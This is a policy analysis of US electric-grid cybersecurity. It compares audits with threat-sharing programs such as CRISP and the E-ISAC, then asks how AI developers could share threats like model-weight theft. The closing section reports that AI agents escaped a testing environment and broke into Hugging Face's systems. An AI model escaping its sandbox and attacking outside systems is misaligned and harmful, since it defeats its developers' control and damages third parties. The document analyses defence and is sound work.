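Eleven addresses a week may be about right, because a utility with one security analyst can investigate that many but couldn't usefully handle thousands. The Department of Energy received 428,391 indicators and defensive measures from Homeland Security in 2021 and only 46,670 in 2022, a drop that an official attributed to better selection. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information* (2026), which covers 2023 and 2024, again found that the department met the law's requirements. This time officials complained of "information-sharing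 fatigue" from the quantity of indicators, although the inspectors found no effect on sharing. The published summary doesn't mention CRISP.

Department officials told the inspectors that they had shared no classified threat information with private sector representatives in 2021 and 2022, and they had earlier said the same about 2019 and 2020. Yet CRISP is usually described as a source of classified information, and Ball says that participants receive both classified and unclassified threat information. The department had started to issue security clearances for sharing such information. It issued none in 2019 and 2020, but 32 were active in 2021 and 67 in 2022.

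The sharing of classified material may have begun after 2022, or the officials and Ball may have used the words differently. For most of CRISP's history, the laboratory probably used classified information to examine the data and gave utilities unclassified conclusions. Those conclusions would still be useful, because a utility mostly needs to know which computer to check, and few cooperatives have a room where staff may legally read a secret document.

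### Sensors on the control systems

The Department of Energy has known for years that CRISP leaves out control systems, and it has tried several ways of adding them. In 2017 it was running a pilot, CYOTE, with four utilities to test whether two-way sharing and analysis of OT data was feasible and effective and could be extended to the whole industry.

In December 2020 the Department of Energy (2020) announced another, the CRISP Essence Integration Pilot. Essence is a sensor developed by NRECA, the cooperatives' trade association. It inspects the content of messages on a control network and checks whether they fit the physics of the grid. For example, if a message reports that a circuit breaker has opened, the current on the line should stop. If measurements show current still flowing, either an instrument is broken or somebody is sending false messages. An attacker with a stolen password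 can make a login look ordinary, but can't easily make the current match a false message.

Five cooperatives were to take part, according to Industrial Cyber's *DOE launches pilot program to help secure OT systems in energy sector*. The E-ISAC planned to analyze their data together with email and website traffic, so analysts could connect a suspicious message in the office with an odd command at a substation. A companion pilot would use sensors that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had already installed at power plants and related sites.

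Combining the two kinds of data would fill the largest gap in the table above. But a test with five utilities is very small, and OT sensors raise problems that border sensors don't, because control equipment varies between substations, some of it is decades old, and utilities are understandably nervous about attaching anything new to it. The E-ISAC's 2026 guide still describes CRISP as monitoring IT networks, so control-system sensors don't seem to have become a normal part of the service five years after the announcement.

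The department had more success extending the existing sensors to other industries. In 2018 it began a pilot that put CRISP technology into oil and natural gas companies, which can now join CRISP for a fee. Ball asked Congress to keep funding the pilot as well.

### The Energy Threat Analysis Center

CRISP sends utilities' data to analysts who may know a lot about hackers but little about a particular substation. The Energy Threat Analysis Center, which the Department of Energy launched in 2023, has utility staff and government experts work on threats together. For example, a government analyst might know that a foreign group has been studying a certain model of relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault. A utility engineer can say whether anyone still uses that model and what would happen if it failed.

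According to Ball, the participants have worked on threats from Russia's war in Ukraine, problems with suppliers, and weaknesses in control equipment. The center also contributes to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the federal cybersecurity agency works with companies across many industries. Nobody has published a count of the threats the center has found or stopped.

Its legal position is unsettled. The department runs it under a 2021 infrastructure law that authorized the underlying program for 2022 through 2026, so that authorization has either lapsed or is about to. On June 29, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Energy Threat Analysis Center Act, which would extend it through 2031. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would make several other changes:

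- The law would mention the center by name for the first time, although it would allow the department to run one and not require it.
- Information shared under the program would be exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws.
- The program would not count as an advisory committee, so its meetings would not have to be public.
- The department would have "sole and unreviewable discretion" over whom it helps, and a utility that received no warning could not claim a right to one.

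The disclosure rule would matter most to a utility's lawyers, because it would still protect the center's participants if the 2015 information sharing law expired. But the bill's new provisions don't include that law's protection from antitrust complaints.

The bill went to the Senate, according to *Congressman Gabe Evans Bipartisan Energy Threat Analysis Center Act Passes U.S. House* (2026), a statement from the office of one of its two sponsors. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) reported after a conference on November 18 that several bipartisan bills on energy cybersecurity were still pending in Congress. Congress can keep funding a federal program after its authorization expires, but the lapse makes it easier for an energy secretary with other priorities to let the program decline.

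The Department of Energy's fiscal year 2027 budget request for its cybersecurity office gives prominence to another priority, Project ARMOR, a plan to strengthen energy sites that the military depends on. CRISP +30 might benefit, since some of the small utilities it subsidized supply such sites, but the money might equally go to fences and new equipment instead.

A second bill, which the House passed the same day, could do more for small utilities. It would authorize $250 million over five years for a cybersecurity program for rural and city-owned utilities, partly to help them join information-sharing programs. Congress would still have to provide the money. At $300,000 a year per utility, $50 million a year would cover the full CRISP costs of about 170 utilities, if the department spent all of it on this rather than on new firewalls or staff.

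## Do these programs defend the grid better than audits do?

If Congress pays for more cybersecurity at small utilities, somebody will have to choose between CRISP sensors and the patched firewalls and access controls that auditors look for at larger companies. The case for the sensors, and for warnings and exercises generally, is an argument with four premises:

1. State attackers change their methods faster than NERC can revise its standards.
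2. Auditors check a fixed list of controls, while the programs follow what attackers are doing now.
3. The utilities most at risk take part in the programs.
4. Utilities that receive a warning act on it.

If all four claims are true, the programs should protect the grid from state attackers better than audits do. Each claim is plausible, but the argument fails if any one is false, and there is less evidence for the later ones.

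The White House (2026) released a national cyber strategy in March that comes close to the view that voluntary programs should replace audits. It warns that cyber defense "should not be reduced to a costly checklist" and promises to streamline regulation (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive), so that companies have the agility to "keep pace with rapidly evolving threats" (quoted in TechRadar). Lighter rules had been businesses' main cybersecurity request to the administration. The view therefore has powerful supporters in a milder form, which would streamline rules rather than replace audits with voluntary programs.

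Ball, who runs the E-ISAC and so has good reason to praise its programs, doesn't accept the conclusion. He agrees that threats change too quickly for standards alone, but he told Congress that the CIP standards are a "common, universal foundation" and that information sharing complements them. He is also a NERC vice president and could hardly have dismissed NERC's standards before Congress. Still, he didn't argue that the programs could stand alone, though he is as well placed as anyone to do so.

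### Do attackers outrun the standards?

NERC's rules change slowly. Utilities have until October 2028 to start the internal network monitoring that might catch a group like Volt Typhoon, six years after CRISP first reported on that group.

Attackers mostly still break in using methods that the old rules address, so for preventing break-ins it matters less that the rules are slow to change. Ball testified that Volt Typhoon often uses publicly known exploits, which are ways of taking advantage of a software flaw. Salt Typhoon commonly enters through routers, firewalls and remote access equipment whose owners haven't installed the available fix. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, also describes firewalls and remote access equipment as Volt Typhoon's usual way in, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*. The CIP standards already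 cover patching and access control. A utility that installs a fix shuts out every group that depends on that flaw, including groups that nobody has identified yet.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins across many industries. In its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32 percent of cases where investigators could identify the method. That figure presumably includes exploits of flaws that had no fix at the time, which patching can't prevent. The shares of other methods changed faster. Deceptive phone calls rose to 11 percent, while deceptive emails fell from 14 percent to 6 percent in a year, so a training rule written for emails would have become less useful.

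The premise is therefore true of things attackers can easily change, such as their network addresses and the stories they tell employees, but much less true of unpatched devices at the edge of the network.

People can accept this premise and still want rules. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law ran a tabletop exercise about an attack by a state, partly to explore how defenders could adapt to attackers' shifting tactics. The center recommended changing how government and industry share threat information and harmonizing security standards.

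### Fixed controls and moving attackers

These programs have advantages over audits. An auditor who confirms that a utility installed its patches on time doesn't learn whether an intruder got in before the patch. A CRISP analyst can search a utility's traffic for a hostile address as soon as the government learns of it. Auditors also concentrate on systems that run the high-voltage grid, so they might miss a group that steals maps and operating manuals from an office network.

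Network monitoring matters most for the devices that state groups prefer to attack. Espionage groups deliberately target routers and remote access equipment because these devices typically can't run the monitoring software that companies put on ordinary computers, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). A sensor at the network border can at least monitor the traffic going in and out of them.

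But the contrast between fixed audits and flexible programs is overstated. The attackers in GridEx follow a script that planners finish before the exercise begins, and most shared warnings describe attacks that a victim has already detected. Regulation also drives much of the investment in detection. For *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, Christopher (2025) surveyed 330 professionals who work on the security of industrial control systems, about a fifth of them in energy. Among those with compliance programs, 72 percent said that compliance had led to investment in logging, monitoring and detection.

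Christopher also asked companies why they had updated their incident response plans. Threat intelligence was a major reason for 41 percent of them, and changes in regulation or feedback from an audit were a major reason for 40 percent. If audits simply froze companies' defenses in place, the second figure should be much lower.

### Who takes part

The utilities "most at risk" could be those whose failure would hurt the most people, or those that a state attacker could most easily enter. Participation looks very good by the first definition, since CRISP covers utilities that serve more than 90 percent of US customers. It looks much worse by the second, because the smallest utilities face the highest cost per customer, and a manager who has never thought about Chinese hackers is unlikely to sign up for a program that looks for them. The companies that volunteer were probably more careful than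 average to begin with.

Even companies that join sharing centers may contribute little. Only 22 percent of respondents to Christopher's survey said they actively contributed information to the centers, while 34 percent said they mainly consumed it. Economists would predict this free riding.

Voluntary members can also leave. Since 2016, the Department of Homeland Security has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes hostile addresses and similar data between computers at companies and agencies. Its participants fell 65 percent, from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The E-ISAC has shown no sign of a similar decline, but its members are free to leave.

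Utilities can't opt out of audits, but federal reliability law doesn't cover local distribution lines, so many small utilities have neither an auditor nor a CRISP sensor.

### Whether warnings lead to action

There is no public figure for how many E-ISAC or CRISP warnings led a utility to act. The best substitute comes from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which warns organizations about internet-connected devices with flaws that ransomware gangs exploit, then rescans them to check for changes. CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities* reports 1,754 warnings in 2023, 173 of them to energy organizations. In 852 cases, or 49 percent, the owner had patched the device, protected it in some other way or taken it offline.

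That measurement is unusually good because CISA checked the devices itself instead of relying on their owners' reports. It has two weaknesses as a guide to the grid programs. Some owners would have fixed their devices without a warning, so the warnings caused fewer than 852 fixes. The warnings were also easy to act on, because each named a particular device with a known flaw. To act on a warning that Volt Typhoon uses ordinary administrative tools, a utility has to search months of records for activity that looks normal. E-ISAC members might be more responsive than the average recipient of a CISA warning, since they chose to join, but they would have harder work to do.

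In the survey for *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report* (Christopher, 2025), 58 percent of the organizations that had received threat intelligence said they had updated their detection rules because of it within the past year, and 53 percent said they had changed which equipment they monitored. An organization could answer yes after a single change in the year. Christopher complains that too many programs collect threat data but "stop short of acting on it".

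A utility that wants to act on a warning may not have the records to do so. Mandiant found that espionage groups had been inside a network for a median of 122 days before anyone discovered them, and many companies keep records for only 90 days. If a warning lists an address that the group used on the day it broke in, a typical victim with 90 days of records will find no match, because it no longer has the records from that day.

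Ball gave Congress one example in which a warning may have helped its recipients. The E-ISAC had circulated the false identities that North Korean workers use to get remote jobs, and members reported receiving applications from those people. He didn't say whether the members recognized the names because of the warning, or whether they rejected any of the applicants for that reason.

### Four chances multiplied together

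A warning stops an intruder only if several things go right, so its effect is a product:

*effect* = *c* × *t* × *a* × *w*

Here *c* is the share of attacks that fall on utilities in the program, *t* is the chance that the warning comes in time, *a* is the chance that the utility acts on it, and *w* is the chance that the action works.

An audited control depends on a similar chain of conditions. The attack has to hit a system that the standards cover, the required control has to address the attacker's method, the control has to be switched on the day of the attack (which may be long after the audit), and it has to work. The table shows both calculations with **hypothetical numbers**, chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic.

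| Step | Warning program | Audited control |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the system under attack | 60% | 50% |
| Comes in time, or addresses the method | 40% | 50% |
| Utility acts, or has the control working that day | 50% | 90% |
| Action or control stops the intruder | 70% | 60% |
| **Attacks stopped** | **8.4%** | **13.5%** |

None of the program's numbers looks very bad alone, but combined they mean that the program stops about 8 attacks in 100. The audited control does better mainly because it is already in place and doesn't depend on anyone reading an email.

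I wouldn't make much of the audited control's lead, because it depends on how many warned utilities act. If 90 percent acted instead of 50 percent, the program would stop 15 percent of attacks and come out ahead. Of these figures, only the 50 percent has any real measurement behind it, and it is close to what CISA found for a different kind of warning. The E-ISAC doesn't publish the share of utilities that act on its warnings and may not have it.

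The formula is more useful for deciding what to improve. If any one of the program's first three numbers rose by half, the program would stop 12.6 percent of attacks. The E-ISAC could achieve this by increasing participation by half, weighted by how often attackers target each participant, or by persuading 75 percent of current participants to act on warnings. The second option would probably cost less, but it wouldn't increase membership.

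The two approaches also help each other. If they worked independently, they would together stop about 21 percent of attacks. But suppose the standards make utilities keep an accurate list of their equipment. A utility with a list can see at once whether it owns the vulnerable router, and if this raises the share that act on warnings from 50 to 75 percent, the two approaches would together stop about 24 percent. In that case, cutting back on audits to pay for more warnings would make the warnings less effective. The true total could be lower than either figure, since patched firewalls and warnings may tend to stop the same attacks.

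### The missing blackouts

As of Ball's testimony, no cyberattack had caused a blackout in North America. Supporters of the standards and supporters of the programs can each claim credit for this, but it is weak evidence for either claim.

The simplest reason is that the outage record is the same for every group, so it can't show which is safer. Utilities with clean audits have had no such outages, but neither have utilities with bad audits, utilities without a CRISP sensor, or tiny utilities that the standards don't cover.

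The lack of outages caused by attackers is also limited evidence of safety. It makes frequent outages unlikely, but it is consistent with either a very safe grid or a moderately unsafe one. The CIP standards became enforceable in 2008, about 17 years before Ball testified. If attackers caused one outage every 17 years on average, the chance of seeing none in that period would be *e*⁻¹, or 37 percent. Even if they caused one every six years on average, the chance would be about 6 percent.

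That calculation treats attacks as independent accidents, but a state chooses when to attack. If Volt Typhoon is saving its access for a war, it will cause no outages for years and then perhaps many in one week.

Smaller losses happen more often than blackouts, so they should be better evidence. In Christopher's survey, which has the most direct comparison, companies under mandatory cybersecurity rules had about as many control-system incidents as other companies, but about 50 percent fewer of those incidents led to financial losses or risks to physical safety. He attributes the difference to rules that make companies identify their critical systems and prove that their safeguards work.

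The result fits the idea that audited controls limit the damage an intruder can do, but it rests on very few cases. About 22 percent of the 330 respondents, or around 73 people, had an incident. Financial losses or data compromise followed 13 percent of the incidents (nine or ten cases), and risks to safety or reliability followed 8 percent (about six cases). That leaves roughly four cases of financial loss at regulated companies against six at unregulated ones, and two cases of safety risk against four. One or two different answers would change the result considerably.

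Regulated companies also tend to be large and able to pay for security even without a rule requiring it. Christopher isn't neutral, since he led FERC's technical work on an earlier version of the CIP standards and now teaches a course on complying with them. His survey is modest evidence for regulation, but it doesn't show whether the E-ISAC's programs would have done better.

### Who notices the intruder

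A sharing center is useful mainly when victims don't find intruders themselves, and Mandiant's investigations from 2025 suggest that they often don't. The victim found the first evidence in 52 percent of cases, an outside organization told the victim in 34 percent, and the attacker did in the other 14 percent, usually to demand a ransom. Excluding the cases that attackers announced, outside organizations made about 40 percent of the discoveries.

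The victims' share had risen from 43 percent the year before, so companies seem to be getting better at finding intrusions themselves. But Mandiant counts only the intrusions it investigated, which leaves out any that nobody found. Its cases come mostly from industries other than electricity, and its summary groups together warnings from security firms, the police and intelligence agencies. Espionage groups stayed hidden for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all cases, so outside help probably matters more against state attackers than the overall figures suggest.

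Audits rarely help with this. An auditor might stumble across an intruder while reading login records, but checking for intruders isn't the job.

One outside warning went to the electric utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which serves two small towns. It generates no electricity and isn't part of the high-voltage system, so the CIP standards didn't apply to it. On a Friday afternoon shortly before Thanksgiving 2023, the FBI phoned to say that Volt Typhoon had broken into its network and those of about 200 other organizations. Nick Lawler, the general manager, told the American Public Power Association that the call sounded like a scam, particularly when the caller asked him to click on a link sent to his personal email. He called the local FBI office to check but remained unconvinced until federal agents arrived on Monday morning.

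Volt Typhoon had been in Littleton's network since February. The group had moved around the network and copied information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid, which would be useful to someone planning an attack. The public had known about Volt Typhoon since May, and CRISP's participants had known something about it since the previous October, four months before the intrusion began.

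An earlier warning might have protected the utility if it had reached the right person. The group got in through a firewall with a known flaw that an outside contractor had failed to patch. According to MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, the flaw was a year old. The most useful measure would have been a routine check of the contractor's work, which is the sort of thing auditors do.

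Monitoring also helped. Littleton had been installing sensors on its control systems under an agreement between the association and the Department of Energy, and they had been running for a month or two when the FBI called. Lawler said they helped confirm how far the intruders had got and when. The sensors came from Dragos, which later published a case study of the intrusion. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* noted that the study focuses on the benefits of the company's own products.

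Accounts differ on how well Littleton had divided up its network. Lawler said its flat structure let anyone with administrator credentials go anywhere, while MITRE's summary credits internal divisions with keeping the intruders out of the control systems. Both could be true if the office network was open inside but some barrier separated it from the control systems.

Government help also left the utility exposed for about another month, because federal officials wanted to keep watching the hackers to learn their methods. CISA's experts then helped it rebuild the network from scratch, which a utility that size doesn't have the staff to do itself.

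### How the government measures threat sharing

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, surveyed 56 industry representatives about the warnings they got from the government. Only 27 percent said the information was timely and actionable to a great or moderate extent, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010).

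GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) found that 14 federal agencies were using 11 methods to share threat information with critical industries. It describes one outside organization that got an FBI briefing about five months after the threat was identified. Nine of the 14 agencies told GAO that limited voluntary sharing by companies was a problem, and CISA said it received very few incident reports through its own system.

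GAO's main criticism was that the government had a national plan with eight initiatives on information sharing but no way to tell whether they made anyone safer. GAO recommended measuring outcomes. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, agreed with the finding but rejected the recommendation. According to HSToday, the office argued that nobody had validated such measures and that developing them would probably take years of research.

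Measuring how many attacks a warning prevented is hard because it requires knowing what would have happened without the warning. But agencies could start with easier measures. CISA's rescanning of vulnerable devices required no new science, and it shows whether a warning reached someone who acted on it. By December 2024, the director's office was planning to include outcome measures in a later version of its plan, and GAO still lists its recommendation as open.

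GAO also asked CISA to assess whether the government was using the right mix of sharing methods. In September 2025, CISA sent GAO meeting notes and agendas for its monthly classified briefings, which show that the briefings took place. GAO considers the recommendation partly addressed.

Most other evaluations count messages. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the 2015 information sharing law had "positively contributed" to sharing, and the numbers it cites are counts of indicators shared. The Homeland Security inspectors showed that such counts can be misleading. Automated Indicator Sharing passed on about one million indicators and defensive measures in 2023 and more than ten million in 2024, but a single company that had joined in March 2024 supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants. The traffic had fallen just as suddenly in 2022, when one federal agency stopped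 contributing.

The inspectors also contacted 135 participants, and ten replied, all of them private companies. The companies the inspectors interviewed found the service useful, which is encouraging but too little evidence to judge a system that costs about $1 million a month to run.

The CIP audits haven't been tested any better than these programs have. NERC walls off the E-ISAC from its enforcement staff, which makes it hard to compare audit results with the break-ins that utilities report.

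### What each one does well

| | Prevention | Detection | Recovery | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIP audits** | Good: auditors check patching and access controls | Some: required logging, and internal monitoring from 2028 | Some: auditors check plans and backups | Best of the four, though it shows compliance more than security |
| **GridEx** | Very little | Very little: the scenario assumes a successful attack | Good: staff practice communication and restoration | Very little: NERC publishes no scores |
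| **E-ISAC** | Some: warnings, and scans for exposed devices | Good, if members search their records | Some: calls and advice during a crisis | None: membership proves nothing |
| **CRISP** | Some: alerts that utilities can load into blocking tools | Good at the network border, poor inside it | Very little | None |

These ratings are judgments based on how each program works, since nobody has measured most of these effects. It is hard to assess whether the programs are "better" because they and audits have different strengths. The programs are probably better than audits at revealing a state attacker who has already got in, and GridEx gives better practice for a crisis than an auditor's check of the written plan. Audits are probably better at keeping the attacker out, and of the four, only audits give outsiders much to rely on.

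How much each function matters depends on what officials expect to happen. The acting head of CISA considers major disruptions of critical infrastructure inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*), and US strategy has moved from prevention toward resilience. Someone who agrees that disruptions are inevitable will value GridEx more highly.

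### Data that would settle it

The E-ISAC could fill in part of the product calculation with little effort. If VISOR, its scanning service, rechecked the same devices a month after each report, the E-ISAC would have a grid figure to compare with CISA's 49 percent. It could also send a randomly chosen half of the less urgent reports a few weeks late, to see how many utilities fix the problem without a warning. Delaying reports is uncomfortable, so the E-ISAC should delay only those about flaws that attackers aren't yet using.

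Comparing whole programs requires testing them against real or realistic intruders. The Department of Energy subsidizes CRISP for small utilities but can't afford to include them all at once, so it could choose the first group by lottery. A year later, a red team would try to break into the networks of the chosen utilities and those still waiting, with permission from their managers but without telling the security staff. The department would record how often the team got in and how long it stayed hidden.

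The test would not have to be very large. Suppose that 20 percent of the utilities without sensors notice the red team within a month, compared with 40 percent of those with sensors. With 50 utilities in each group, that gap would be a little more than twice its standard error, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more utilities.

Audits are harder to assign by lottery, because a regulator can't easily exempt companies from the law at random. But the CIP rules get much stricter at each boundary between the low, medium and high impact ratings, and a utility just above a boundary may be almost identical to one just below it. If red teams had much more trouble breaking into the utilities just above a boundary, the stricter rules would be the likely reason.

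The red team would have to behave like Volt Typhoon, using known flaws and the victim's own tools, and it would have to be patient, which is expensive. Someone would also need to give the CRISP laboratory some of the team's addresses in advance, as an intelligence agency might give it a real group's. Otherwise the test would leave out CRISP's main advantage over a commercial sensor.

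## A threat-sharing center for AI developers

AI developers that wanted to copy the E-ISAC could build on steps already taken. By late 2026, six developers had agreed to share information with each other, CISA had published instructions for reporting AI incidents, and the White House had asked for a federal sharing center.

### What exists in late 2026

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group for the largest AI developers. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

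- flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" (inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards),
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or to manipulate them, and
- model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with making biological weapons.

The six companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The agreement also limits how members can use a report. For example, they may use it to detect threats, prepare for incidents or test models for dangerous abilities, but not to improve a product in ways unrelated to safety or security.

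Weight theft falls under the threats category, which includes attackers' identities, methods and indicators, but most of what the Frontier Model Forum has described publicly concerns misuse. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and guidance on prompts that could help with cyber or biological attacks. It doesn't give the number of reports or mention a warning about an intruder. The Forum says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, which is plausible, but the only public evidence is the Forum's own statement.

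The AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the Department of Homeland Security to work with the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to set up a federal AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the center was still the subject of a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already did.

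There has been no public sign of a launch since. On November 12 President Trump's AI task force was still discussing national standards for how developers share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A separate, private organization that also calls itself the AI-ISAC held its launch event in October 2025, as it announced in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

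Even if the federal center opened, it might not do much to protect model weights. Under the plan, it would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. It would therefore mainly inform hospitals, banks and utilities about attacks involving AI, which is a different job from protecting the companies that build the models.

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, explains how companies that build or use AI can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities to the agency. The playbook is only advice, so its value depends on how much companies trust CISA and on the legal protection for what they send. Both look uncertain. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the task force have left CISA out, and the 2015 information sharing law is due to expire on December 11.

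The government opened one AI-related clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in 2026, but it handles software flaws that AI models discover, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The role of AI developers in the program is to find flaws in other people's software. In August, CISA reduced the program to sorting reports and removing duplicates before the reports enter an existing disclosure system, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

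### What a warning about weight theft would contain

Stealing a model's weights takes more than one step, and different people notice different steps, so a sharing center would need to collect several kinds of evidence.

| What happens | Who probably notices first | What other developers could do |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar address connects to a server that stores weights | The developer or its cloud company | Search their own records for the address |
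| A stranger offers an engineer money for "consulting" on internal systems | The engineer | Ask their staff about similar offers |
| A job applicant turns out to have a false identity | Hiring staff | Check applicants and recent hires for the same details |
| A supplier sends out a software update that an attacker has altered | The supplier or a security firm | Remove the update and check the systems it reached |
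| A contractor's account logs in at odd hours and looks through storage folders | The developer | Check what the same contractor can reach in their systems |

Suppose a research consultancy writes to one engineer at each of four developers in the same month. Each engineer tells a manager, who treats the message as spam. Someone who saw all four messages would notice that every recipient works on the software that loads model weights onto chips, which makes the consultancy look much more like a front for spies.

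For AI developers, evidence about people and suppliers may matter more than network addresses, though addresses are easiest to share. A state that wants the best models has few targets and good reason to try them all, so a warning from one developer is very likely to concern the others. But with so few targets, attackers can use a new server for each, and an address seen by one developer may not help the rest. A false identity or a compromised supplier is harder to replace, so attackers are more likely to reuse it.

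Warnings about theft are different from reports about customers who misuse a model. A developer can close the account of a customer who tries to get instructions for a nerve agent and tell other companies what the customer typed, but closing an account won't recover weights that an intruder has copied. Different staff also investigate theft, and they need records of logins, file transfers and building access.

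Distillation is a borderline case because a customer copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training a cheaper model on the better one's answers. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to share signs of distillation through the Forum, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that relays reporting by Bloomberg. This is the clearest public example of the agreement protecting the models themselves, but the shared evidence consists of customer accounts and their questions, so we can infer little from it about whether the companies would share news of a break-in.

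A center could handle reports of both misuse and attempted theft, as long as it kept them apart. Misuse happens every day and would produce far more reports than attempted theft. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that channels for frontier AI should focus on "signal rather than volume" (Meserole (2026)). The same foreign group could appear in both sets of reports, so a few analysts would need access to both.

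### Six rivals instead of thousands of neighbors

Utilities mostly serve separate territories, so one can admit a mistake to another without losing customers. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, compete for the same engineers, and want to know how each other's systems work.

Companies cite antitrust law more often than any other obstacle, because an exchange of sensitive business information between rivals can count as evidence of an illegal agreement. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say in private that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security. In a 2024 analysis that Just Security also quotes, the Institute for Law & AI expected cautious legal departments to block significant cooperation without official guidance or a legal exemption.

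This obstacle is smaller than it sounds for weight theft. While the 2015 law lasts, its antitrust exemption should cover sharing a hostile address or an attacker's method, but it is less clear that it covers sharing suspicions about a recruiter or doubts about a supplier. A list of people whom rival companies had agreed not to hire would look especially bad, since the Justice Department sued Google and five other technology companies in 2010 over agreements not to approach each other's employees. Developers could reduce the risk by sharing only details from confirmed fake applications, such as a phone number or bank account, and leaving hiring decisions to each company.

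Members of Congress have proposed wider exemptions. Representative Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June 2026, would protect companies that exchange information about certain AI security risks in good faith and only for security purposes. It would also protect companies that coordinate delays to reduce those risks. Protecting coordinated delays is a much bigger change, because an agreement between rivals to hold something back is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. A center that only passes on warnings doesn't need that protection.

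In July, Senators Schiff, a Democrat, and Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), which also deals with antitrust law and the sharing of frontier model risks. According to AIP's bill tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), both the Senate and House versions date from July 23, and the House version had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors.

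An exemption wouldn't help with trade secrets. Suppose a developer reports that an intruder copied one whole model, 1.5 terabytes, before staff cut the connection. If the company stores each of the model's learned numbers in one byte, rivals could work out that the model has about 1.5 trillion of them, a figure the company may never have published. Other companies need some idea of the size to recognize a suspicious transfer, so a center could describe it as "more than 500 gigabytes".

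Anonymity is also weaker in a small group. The E-ISAC can hide one cooperative among more than 1,900 organizations. If the Forum sent an anonymous warning to its members, each recipient would have only five companies to guess from, and a mention of Google's own chips would probably identify the source. A developer that reports a break-in therefore has to assume that its rivals will know it was the victim, and that someone might tell a customer.

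A small group does discourage free riding, because six companies soon notice which members only listen, and those members lose goodwill. Rivalry gives a developer less reason to help prevent thefts, since it might gain customers when a competitor admits to one. But a stolen copy of any leading model could also compete with every developer's products and might lead to stricter rules for all of them, so even a selfish company has some reason to warn the others.

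The grid analogy is weakest on who holds the evidence. A utility usually owns its substations and keeps its own records, whereas AI developers rent much of their computing power. If a technician at a rented data center attaches a device to a server that holds model weights, the evidence may be in the data center's door log and the cloud company's hardware alarms but not in the developer's records. Chip makers similarly learn about flaws in their products from customers worldwide.

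Three of the Forum's members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, run large cloud businesses. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, isn't a member, and neither are specialist data center companies such as CoreWeave. The three cloud companies also build AI models, so a developer that reports a weakness to its cloud supplier may be reporting it to a competitor. Cloud companies also promise their customers confidentiality, so one that finds an intruder on a developer's servers needs that developer's permission to warn other developers. A center could have its members give that permission in advance, limited to the intruder's methods and network addresses.

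### The Hugging Face breach as a test

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish and download AI models. An intruder attacked its systems between July 11 and 13, 2026, and the company disclosed the breach on July 16. On July 20 OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and moved to contain them. These dates come from OpenAI's August technical report on the incident. CNA reported that the agents had broken out of a testing environment.

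A shared channel could have helped at three points:

1. **During the attack.** If Hugging Face had noticed the intruder on July 11 and sent its addresses to every AI developer that day, OpenAI might have recognized its own traffic and stopped the agents up to two days sooner. But Hugging Face isn't a member of the Forum, and a company under attack has little reason to suspect a rival's safety test.
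2. **Between the attack and the disclosure.** A private report on July 13 would have let OpenAI start looking for the cause three days before the public notice.
3. **After the disclosure.** From July 16 anybody at OpenAI could have read that Hugging Face had been attacked, and it still took four days to make the connection. Technical details that the public notice left out might have shortened that, though some of the delay was probably the time OpenAI needed to search its own records.

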